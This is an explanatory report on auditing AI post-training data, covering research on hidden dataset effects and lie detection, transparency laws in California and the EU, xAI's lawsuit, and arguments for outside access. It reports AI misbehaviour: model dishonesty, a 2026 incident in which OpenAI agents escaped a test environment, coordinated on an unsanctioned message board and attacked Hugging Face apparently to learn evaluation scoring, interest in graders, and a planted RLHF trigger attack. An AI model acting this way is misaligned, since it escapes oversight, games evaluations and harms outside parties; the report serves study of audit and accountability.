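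The collection can't show how often ordinary training data has hidden effects, because Ye and colleagues selected these datasets for having them. They also chose the 64 datasets in the human test to cover a range of difficulty rather than at random. All the datasets are machine-made and tiny compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, where 150 unusual records might have no noticeable effect. Many of the changes in behaviour were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

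Still, most of the effects carried over to other models. When the team trained five other models on each dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets changed the behaviour of all five, as did 53 per cent of those whose effects AI judges had failed to predict. The study therefore shows that a dataset can pass a careful reading and still change a model, but how often this happens in normal development is unknown. At least one case arose unintentionally, since Anthropic found that business training had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

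### Predicting behaviour before training

If reading is unreliable, an auditor could run the data through a model and calculate its likely effect. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a way to do this without any training. It used datasets that seemed unrelated to pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom but changed how often a model named one of these as its favourite. Keyword searches and screening by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the datasets.

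Their method runs every training example through the untrained model and averages the internal activations. It then adds that average to the model's activations while the model answers a test question:

new activation = original activation + α × average activation for the training data

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model names pandas more often after the push, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. The table compares the predictions for Qwen3-14B with the results of actual training.

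| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but greatly underestimated the effect. It predicted a small rise for New York, but training almost eliminated that answer. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but an auditor who didn't know the outcome couldn't tell which value was best. Every record in these datasets came from a biased source. Real post-training data would almost certainly mix biased and normal records, a case the researchers left for later work.

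Prediction also saved little computing time in absolute terms. For the panda data, it took about seven and a half minutes on one processor, while training took 42 minutes. An auditor with a dataset of that size and a suitable model could train the model and test it. Prediction would save much more time on a commercial training run, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested it at that scale.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions would bring out bad behaviour after training on harmful data. They ran 822 questions and the training prompts through the original model and measured how far each question's internal representation was from the average for the training prompts. Questions closer to the average tended to produce more harmful answers after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean distance ranked the questions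 perfectly. The researchers grouped similar questions together and reported results from the layer that worked best, which probably makes the relationship look stronger. The method also starts from data already known to be harmful, so it predicts which questions will bring out bad behaviour but not whether a new dataset will cause it.

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues try to predict whether a dataset will cause broad misalignment. They conclude that many such failures are predictable in supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, but that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide developers in choosing data. They haven't tested larger datasets or reinforcement learning.

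The methods of Wang and Li and their colleagues both require the training data and the model as it was before that training. If a commercial developer released its fine-tuning data but kept its earlier checkpoints private, outsiders could apply these methods only to a substitute model, which might respond differently to the same data.

### Which resources matter for which audit

In experiments published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much each of an auditor's resources helps. They used small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had, measured by the size of its network. They repeated this for three tasks.

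| Task | Resources that mattered most | Resource that mattered little |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | Queries and computing power | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped in the answer to a different question | Access to the model's internals | Computing power |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | Access to one internal layer | Computing power |

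The first task depends on averages of the model's outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate. For auditors with reasonably large networks, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the model reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

For the other two tasks, the researchers measured how often the auditor ranked a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. An auditor that saw only a classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 at detecting swapped answers, however many queries it made. Seeing the classifier's raw score behind each answer raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average, and access to some of the classifier's internal layers raised it further.

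For lie detection, the researchers used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Seeing the internal layer closest to the output raised the auditor's average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More conversations partly made up for a lack of access to internal layers. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer.

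These scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, where the instructions told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average with full access and the most conversations fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra access or data sometimes made the result worse. The other two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had built, so the results are a better guide to how the resources trade off than to how much access an audit of a commercial chatbot would need.

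The "data" in the paper's title means queries. Training data was not one of the three resources, though Goyal and colleagues suggest adding it in future work. Such a study could give the training records to only some auditors while keeping model access the same for all of them. The auditing game did not include this comparison.

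## What inspection can mean, and what the law requires

A developer that agrees to open its fine-tuning data to inspection might publish a short summary, let an auditor read the data in a locked room, or put every record online. California and the European Union require public summaries of training data, including the data used for fine-tuning. A summary can show what kinds of data a developer used, but not which answers its labellers rejected. Neither law gives outside researchers a right to read the records.

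### Access to a model and access to its history

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took the terms black-box and white-box access from software testing and added the term outside-the-box access. It also describes two levels between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives an auditor a few internal details, such as token probabilities. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any analysis on the model's internals but not copy its weights.

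A developer can give full access to a model without disclosing how it was trained, or release training data without the model. Gemma 3's weights are public but its post-training data isn't, while Anthropic released its 2022 preference data but not the models trained on it. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a fault if they have the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the attempt.

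In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur divide what an auditor might see into the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" and the trained model. They use Facebook's news feed to show why the training procedure matters. Around 2017, the ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An auditor who read only the posts and reactions wouldn't have seen the weight. Similarly, someone who read only ChatGPT users' ratings wouldn't have known how much they counted in GPT-4o's training.

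The skeleton is the design of a system, including how its parts connect, without the learned weights. It could show, for example, that a separate filter blocks some of a chatbot's answers after the model has written them. A missing output may then be due to the filter rather than post-training. An auditor who can only send queries can't test the filter separately from the model.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because its answers are direct evidence about the specific system under audit. They accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which often matter in assigning blame under US law. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what queries miss, but both groups support access beyond queries when an audit's purpose requires it.

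Cen and Alur count the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box access. A contract or law that promised an auditor "white-box access" would therefore need to list what that access included.

### From a public summary to a full release

Suppose an auditor finds that a base model often makes blunt remarks about bad poems but the finished chatbot almost never does. The table shows what the auditor might learn about the cause from each of six levels of inspection.

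| Degree of inspection | What the auditor sees | What it might show about the blunt remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Broad kinds of data and where they came from | That people or other models judged the chatbot's answers |
| Detailed documentation | Labelling instructions, filtering rules, reward weights and the models that wrote the data | An instruction to prefer encouraging comments |
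| Confidential reading | The records themselves, under a duty of secrecy | Pairs in which a blunt comment lost to a polite one |
| Queries that the developer runs | Counts and scores, but not the records | How often blunt comments lost |
| Demand from a regulator or court | Whatever the order covers | Possibly any of the above, including material the developer wanted to withhold |
| Full public release | Everything, with no limit on who reads it | The same pairs, and a chance for anyone to retrain the model without them |

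Documentation and records can reveal different things. Chehbouni and colleagues found the harmful replies among the preferred ones in Anthropic's data only by reading the pairs. Someone reading Olmo 3's Think data would need Ai2's documentation to learn which models wrote the answers.

Documentation can also make the work look more orderly than it was. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that developers build datasets through improvised and repeated decisions, then describe the process as a clean sequence. Orr thinks accountability requires knowing both what a developer included and why. In the poem example, the same preference pairs could result from a developer discouraging blunt remarks to protect beginners' feelings or from its labellers simply disliking such remarks.

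Casper and colleagues describe a way for an auditor to analyze data that never leaves the developer. The auditor receives a mock model and mock dataset, writes a program that works on them, and sends the program to the developer to run on the real model and data. This method suits an auditor with a specific suspicion. For example, someone who suspected that Anthropic's preference data linked certain groups with danger could have used it to count the identity terms.

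It is less useful for finding a problem that nobody has thought of. Chehbouni and colleagues might never have thought to count replies that consisted only of punctuation if they hadn't read some conversations first. The developer also has to check each program, because one that printed the first thousand records would copy the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone else settle the dispute.

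For auditors who need to explore freely, they propose secure rooms at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to examine nuclear facilities in person. Financial auditing offers a legal model, with confidentiality training, non-disclosure clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. But confidentiality limits what the public can check. If an auditor reports that labellers rejected blunt comments but may not quote the records, readers can't tell whether "blunt" was a fair description.

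A court can compel a developer to say what it trained on, but someone still has to judge whether the answer is complete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September hearing in a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful".

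### Checking that the data shown is the data used

The plaintiffs in that case could point out that nine issues was an implausibly small number. An auditor who receives a file of preference pairs has a harder time detecting omissions, because a developer could leave out an embarrassing batch without making the rest look odd.

One partial safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code. If the developer deposits the code with a third party before training, an auditor can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. A matching code doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that file or used no others.

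Retraining would provide stronger evidence. The auditor would start from the checkpoint before a stage of training, repeat that stage with the disclosed data and compare the result with the developer's model. If OpenAI had disclosed GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data but left out the examples that mention goblins, a model retrained on that data would probably have mentioned goblins less often than GPT-5.5 does. Small differences would prove little, because chance also affects the result of training. Most auditors couldn't afford to repeat a leading developer's post-training.

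Auditors can instead look for traces of particular records in the finished model. The usual tests check whether the model can reproduce a record or gives it an unusually high probability. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) explains that these tests work poorly for reinforcement learning, which changes how a model responds more than it makes the model memorise text.

Chen and colleagues, who work at Google, designed a test for one specific broken promise. Many providers tell business customers that they won't train on documents those customers upload. To check, an auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives better ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a short string of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, its next model should be slightly more likely to produce the pattern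 when it sees the marker. The auditor measures this with a score:

score = average of [log P(pattern, given a marked document) − log P(pattern, given a clean document)]

P is the probability the model gives to the pattern. If the marker raised that probability from 0.001 to 0.002 in every document, the score would be the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A score near zero would mean the marker made no difference.

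For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without them. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the models trained without the documents. At that threshold, it correctly flagged 67 per cent of the models trained with the documents on a question-answering task and 60 per cent on a meeting-summary task. The plausible range for the 67 per cent figure is 33 to 77 per cent.

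The chance that an accusation is right also depends on how common cheating is. If half of all providers broke the promise, about 87 per cent of the accusations on the first task would be correct. If only one in ten did, the figure would fall to 43 per cent.

The planted records made up 1 per cent of the training data, which would be about 310 in a set of 31,000. They would also have to get through the provider's filtering. The test as designed needs token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Chen and colleagues call their work a feasibility study. A test like this might catch a developer using data it had denied using, but it can't establish that a disclosed dataset is complete. To check completeness, an auditor would still depend largely on the developer's own logs and on penalties for lying.

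### What California's law covers

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the amended text, which lists 12 topics for a "high-level summary":

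- where the datasets came from or who owns them
- how they serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain
- what types of data points or labels they contain
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
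- when the developer collected them
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The law covers fine-tuning data because it defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3110*). Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that a company that fine-tunes another developer's model can also fall under the law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that adapt outside models to check whether they legally count as developers. The narrow exemptions cover systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

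The statute doesn't mention RLHF or preference pairs, but it requires a summary of datasets used "in the development" of the system. That wording seems broad enough to include preference pairs, even if a developer argues that pairs used to train a reward model aren't data used to train the chatbot itself.

Two of the topics relate indirectly to removed content. The developer must describe the types of labels in labelled data and say why it cleaned or modified a dataset. A developer could probably satisfy the first requirement by stating that its labels mark answers as chosen or rejected, and the second by stating that it removed harmful text. It wouldn't have to publish a rejected answer, the labelling instructions or the rules for deciding what was harmful.

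### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that its users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It puts the size of the datasets at "trillions of tokens". It says that in cleaning the data it tries to reduce the amount of personal information and uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy.

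OpenAI doesn't separate post-training from pretraining in this summary. The user ratings that may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery would come under information from users, and the fine-tuning examples that mention goblins might come under synthetic data, so a reader wouldn't learn that either existed.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first filing as similarly general. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the company's sources as web crawling, its own products, licensed data, human annotation and model-generated data. "Human annotation" presumably includes workers' choices between answers, but readers can't tell from the phrase what those workers prefer.

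Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that an AI-text detector classified Anthropic's filing as entirely machine-written, and that the filing's title still included the word "DRAFT". Detectors can be wrong, and a machine-written summary can be accurate, but the title suggests that Anthropic didn't edit the filing very carefully.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis named the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance and enforce the rules. It is unclear how much detail the state can require, and xAI's lawsuit may help settle that.

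### xAI's challenge in court

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The legal commentator Julius Hattingh explains xAI's objection that the law would destroy its trade secrets by forcing it to reveal them. The company argues that this would be an unconstitutional taking of property.

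xAI's other main claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. The result may depend on which legal test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to that interest. California says the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state can require more easily.

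On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning on speech. Bernal found that the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

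Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under this test, but had not shown that it was likely to win. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he accepted that later evidence might show they are of limited use, or that the law demands more than its purpose requires. Consumers' curiosity alone would generally not be enough to justify the law.

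xAI also argued that California was trying to influence the views its models express by targeting the data that goes into them. Bernal saw no sign of this in the statute. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model has trained on medical data, and added that consumers may also consider political bias when they choose a model. The legal think tank LawAI notes that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias or on their measures against it.

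Bernal rejected the argument that the law was too vague, at least for now, because a detailed list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", which might be unclear alone. xAI had also pointed out that the law refers to "training" data in one place and to data used in "development" in another. Bernal left the meaning of these terms open, writing that interpreting them would require more evidence about what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the words. The answer matters for post-training because it could determine whether the preference pairs used to train a reward model belong in the summary.

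xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In its May brief, which MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises, xAI argued that curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had relied on speculation that a better one might emerge. Bonta replied in July that information to help consumers choose a product is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported a relaxed test for laws of this kind in a brief it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

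The two sides also disagree about how much a summary can reveal. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI has posted its own summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties.

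The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily suspend enforcement against xAI, and Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal ends.

The same court recently upheld part of another disclosure scheme and blocked the rest. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but not, for now, their indirect emissions or climate-related financial risks. The judges could similarly uphold some of AB 2013's 12 topics and block others. Even if California won completely, the training records would stay private, because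 the law requires only a summary of them.

### The European Union's summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Academic researchers were part of the pressure for the rule, as they were in California, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The European Commission supplies a template, and its guidance asks providers to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so preference data falls within the summary's scope.

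The template covers six kinds of source: public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, data from the provider's own web crawlers, user data and synthetic data. Providers also report the size of the data in broad bands. None of these categories separates the data used to teach a model facts from the data used to teach it which answers to avoid. A batch of preference pairs could appear under private, user or synthetic data, depending on who wrote and judged the answers.

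The duty began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions in the documents accompanying their models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also found no summary from a leading developer that followed the template.

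Several companies have filed one since, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic had not done so when Fable 5 was its leading model, though it described the training data in a paragraph of its own. Google answered only three of the form's six questions about sources, while Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six. Those answers show that the three companies use every kind of data the form asks about, but not how their models came to behave differently.

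The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they selected and filtered training data, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These documents may reveal more about removed content than the public form does. The Commission can also evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. It must not disclose confidential material, so the public would depend on its conclusions.

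### Laws that require audits

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law, SB 315, includes rules on access, record-keeping and publishing results. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the audits support that duty. The Coalition's account mentions no right to read training data.

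The purpose of the audits will probably limit what auditors ask for. If a developer claimed that post-training had made its model refuse to help with biological weapons, an auditor might want to see the data behind the claim, but would have little reason to ask why the model had stopped making blunt remarks about poetry.

An audit law can also leave out the training data. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must calculate how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, normally from records of the tool's use. The city's rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the tool itself. California's privacy act requires some businesses to assess the risks of their data processing, but states that they need not "divulge trade secrets".

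Two more states are preparing rules for the auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license them. California passed one law this year to develop standards and another, AB 1405, to create a public register. AB 1405 bans anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit. An academic team might need to register before publishing a study like that of Chehbouni and colleagues, depending on what the state counts as an audit.

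### The investigation at OpenAI's offices

Outside inspection of a leading developer still depends largely on terms that the developer accepts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

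The incident didn't trigger California's mandatory reporting rules either. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

Unlike ordinary ChatGPT customers, the investigators could not put questions to the model they were studying. Cen and Alur regard that kind of access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. But the investigators learned things no customer could. METR, the independent evaluator that published the findings in August, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

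METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic had noticed a similar interest in graders when it reviewed the training of Claude Opus 4.8. To learn whether OpenAI's training had rewarded that interest, an investigator would probably need the tasks, rewards and transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. None of the terms that Goyal and colleagues describe gave the three researchers a right to see those records.

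## The argument for outside access, premise by premise

Supporters of outside access think independent auditors should have the right to see training records that the investigators at OpenAI's offices lacked. Their argument has six premises:

1. Post-training decides much of what millions of users see and don't see.
2. Some of those decisions affect people who had no part in them.
3. Tests of outputs alone can't establish what post-training removed, or why.
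4. Auditors who see the fine-tuning data and the base checkpoint can establish more.
5. Developers' own reviews are no substitute.
6. Developers can contain the costs of confidential access.

They conclude that independent auditors should be able to inspect proprietary fine-tuning data.

The premises are mostly claims of fact, but the conclusion is about what ought to happen. To reach it, a supporter must also hold that when a private decision affects many outsiders, someone independent should be able to check it at a reasonable cost. Many countries accept this principle for company accounts and food. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) base their proposal on that comparison. They want auditors to examine AI developers' confidential information and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such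 as METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain work from the plan.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of the case. It listed 11 things that companies using RLHF in high-stakes products should disclose to the public, auditors or both. Five concern the data: what went into pretraining, how the company chose its labellers, how it chose the examples they judged, what kind of judgement they gave, and how it checked their work. Two concern the reward model, including how it handled disagreement between labellers. The other four cover tests of the finished model, audits, expected failures and plans for correcting them.

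Every item on that list is a description or a report, so a company could supply all 11 without showing anyone a preference pair. Later proposals go further, though not always clearly. Brundage and colleagues' table of what auditors might see includes board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with staff. The table mentions only summaries of training data, but their glossary counts the data itself as part of white-box access.

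### Summaries, inspection or publication

Someone could accept part of the argument and stop at public summaries, or go beyond it and ask developers to publish everything.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else its supporters must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries are enough | 1 and 2 | The records would add too little to justify the cost of showing them |
| Independent auditors should inspect the data in confidence | All six | An independent check is worth the costs that remain |
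| Developers should publish everything | 1 to 5 | The costs of publication are bearable, and confidential audits wouldn't be enough |

California and the European Union have so far required only summaries of training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three weaknesses in such rules, two of which arise once a rule is in force: companies may not comply, and even full compliance may change neither developers' practices nor public understanding. Both problems have occurred. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported in March 2026 that only four providers had published the EU summary, all makers of small or open-source models. Larger companies filed later, but summaries as vague as OpenAI's for California give readers little to act on.

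Ai2 comes close to publishing everything for Olmo 3. Nathan Lambert, who worked on that model, gives a good reason for openness in Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*: it brings "new and unexpectedly useful people into the conversation". Chehbouni and colleagues, for example, could audit Anthropic's public preference data without needing anyone's permission. But developers had also trained more than 200 models on that data, which shows how readily rivals would reuse a newer set.

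A developer may not be free to publish its data anyway. Lambert says he bought preference data at Hugging Face intending to release it, but lawyers and contract terms delayed or stopped several releases. He objects that vendors sell the data and then control how the buyer can use it. Confidential inspection might also need a vendor's consent, but a developer could get that into the contract more easily than a right to publish the data.

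### Who decides, and for whom

Other steps besides post-training also affect what users see. A filter may have removed the material before pretraining, or a separate program may block an answer after the model writes it. This is why the first premise includes the words "much of". An auditor who looked only at fine-tuning data could wrongly blame that data for a gap with another cause.

xAI raises a different kind of objection in its lawsuit against California, where it argues that disclosure rules compel it to speak. On this view, deciding what a chatbot will say is something like editing, and nobody inspects a newspaper's rejected drafts. However, confidential inspection doesn't make a company say anything to the public, so the objection applies more strongly to the summaries that California already requires. A newspaper's readers also all see the same pages and can compare them with a competitor's.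 Chatbot users each get a private answer, with no sign of what the model might otherwise have written.

The people whose judgements shape those answers are a small and unusual group. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI also chose labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers. Other studies had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but Casper and colleagues said the exact cause was unclear. The choice of labellers was one possible cause, but outsiders could not test it.

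Some of the people affected never use the chatbot. If a user asks whether a post is true, any bias the model has about the poster's job could affect the poster, who isn't part of the conversation. The proposal would reveal how a model was made only to an auditor, and only when enough was at stake, which responds to the objection that being affected by a product doesn't entitle anyone to know how it was made. Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction or self-harm. Those categories would arguably cover a model that refuses safe questions about some ethnic groups, but probably not one that tells 30 pupils much the same story.

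### Judging a model by its answers

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue more carefully for judging a model by its outputs rather than by how it was made. Testing outputs gives direct evidence about a model, works on every company's product, and still works after a company changes its training methods. It also costs less than studying each developer's whole process and exposes no proprietary data. They conclude that access to the entire process is often unnecessary. If a model refuses a safe question because the question mentions Hispanic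 people, the user has a valid complaint regardless of what the training records contain.

This view exposes a weakness in the third premise. Researchers have measured the loss of variety by querying base and post-trained models, without opening any training records. Outsiders don't have access to the base models for Claude or ChatGPT. If auditors could query them, they could learn a good deal about what post-training removed. That half of the premise therefore supports access to checkpoints more than access to data.

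Finding out why a model's outputs changed is harder. If blunt comments on bad poems have become rare, the cause could be the labelling instructions, the labellers' own taste, or the weight of one reward against another, and the model's answers would look the same in each case. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't settle this, or show whether a developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. RLHF also trains a model to win people's approval, so its failures tend to be ones that human judges struggle to notice.

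Cen and Alur suggest a way to decide how much access an audit needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that a model treats two groups equally, and sets in advance the standard of proof for overturning it. Whoever challenges the presumption has the burden of proof, and the standard determines what the auditor needs to see. An auditor could start with queries and request records only if the queries couldn't settle the matter. This would spare developers many intrusions, but it depends on someone having a suspicion to test.

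### What auditors could learn from the records

A planted trigger might never arouse suspicion. RLHF relies on many labellers, and a malicious one could choose harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The finished model might then behave well until someone typed that phrase. An auditor who could only query the model would have to guess the phrase, but one with the preference pairs could search for wording that often appears in prompts where the chosen answer is harmful. When Casper and colleagues described this risk in 2023, it was unclear how feasible the attack was in RLHF, though a similar attack on instruction tuning had needed very few examples.

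Auditors are much worse at predicting what ordinary-looking data will do. In the Transluce study, researchers who read small datasets did little better than chance, and the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game had the model's weights as well as its data. The fourth premise says only that auditors can establish more with the data than without it, so these results don't refute it, but no one has yet measured how much more. The answer may also vary between models, so an access rule that suits one could be wrong for another. When Goyal and colleagues gave their lie detector only the text of a model's replies, it scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

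The amount of data is another obstacle. Reading Olmo 3's 2.27 million "Think" SFT examples at one a minute would take about 19 years of full-time work. Auditors can sample instead. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations, enough to estimate the share of each type of answer to within about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling is much worse at finding something rare. If there were 150 odd records among Olmo 3's examples, a random sample of 4,200 would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. Software can search every record, but someone has to specify what to search for.

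Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related complaint about the burden on developers in a June Techdirt article. He opposed a California bill that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they trained on, arguing that much of the information doesn't exist and that the bill would entrench the largest companies. His objection is weaker here, because a developer already has its fine-tuning files and wouldn't need to trace who owns each item. His worry about smaller companies still applies if each must pay for auditors.

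Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Orr (2024) draws on interviews with dataset creators and concludes that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgements and trade-offs, within the limits their organisations set. This would be a serious objection to giving auditors only the dataset, so they should get more than that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see decision logs, request tickets and message threads, and to interview staff. Documents written at the time are the most useful of these, since Orr warns that developers tend to give a neater account afterwards.

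Inspection also gives a company a reason to prepare its data for inspectors. It could leave out an embarrassing batch, or it could suppress the same answers through a pretraining filter or the weight of a reward instead of through the preference pairs. In the second case, even an accurate copy of the pairs would mislead auditors, so they would need to examine every stage of training.

Even then, they couldn't easily prove that the files were complete. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a test for whether a developer used a particular prompt in that kind of training. It requires token scores from the released model and a copy of the base model or something very close to it. The method doesn't directly extend to training on subjective preferences, so it wouldn't help with preference pairs.

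Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Audits at the third level would catch most concealment, using random samples of logs and records of how the company used its computers, but Brundage and colleagues consider this at least very difficult today.

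### Whether developers can check themselves

The best evidence against the fifth premise is that developers have traced behaviors to their causes in training. Anthropic traced some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty to its business training, and OpenAI traced the goblins to a single reward. Outsiders have found nothing comparable in a commercial model. Staff know how the data was produced and can retrain a model to test an explanation.

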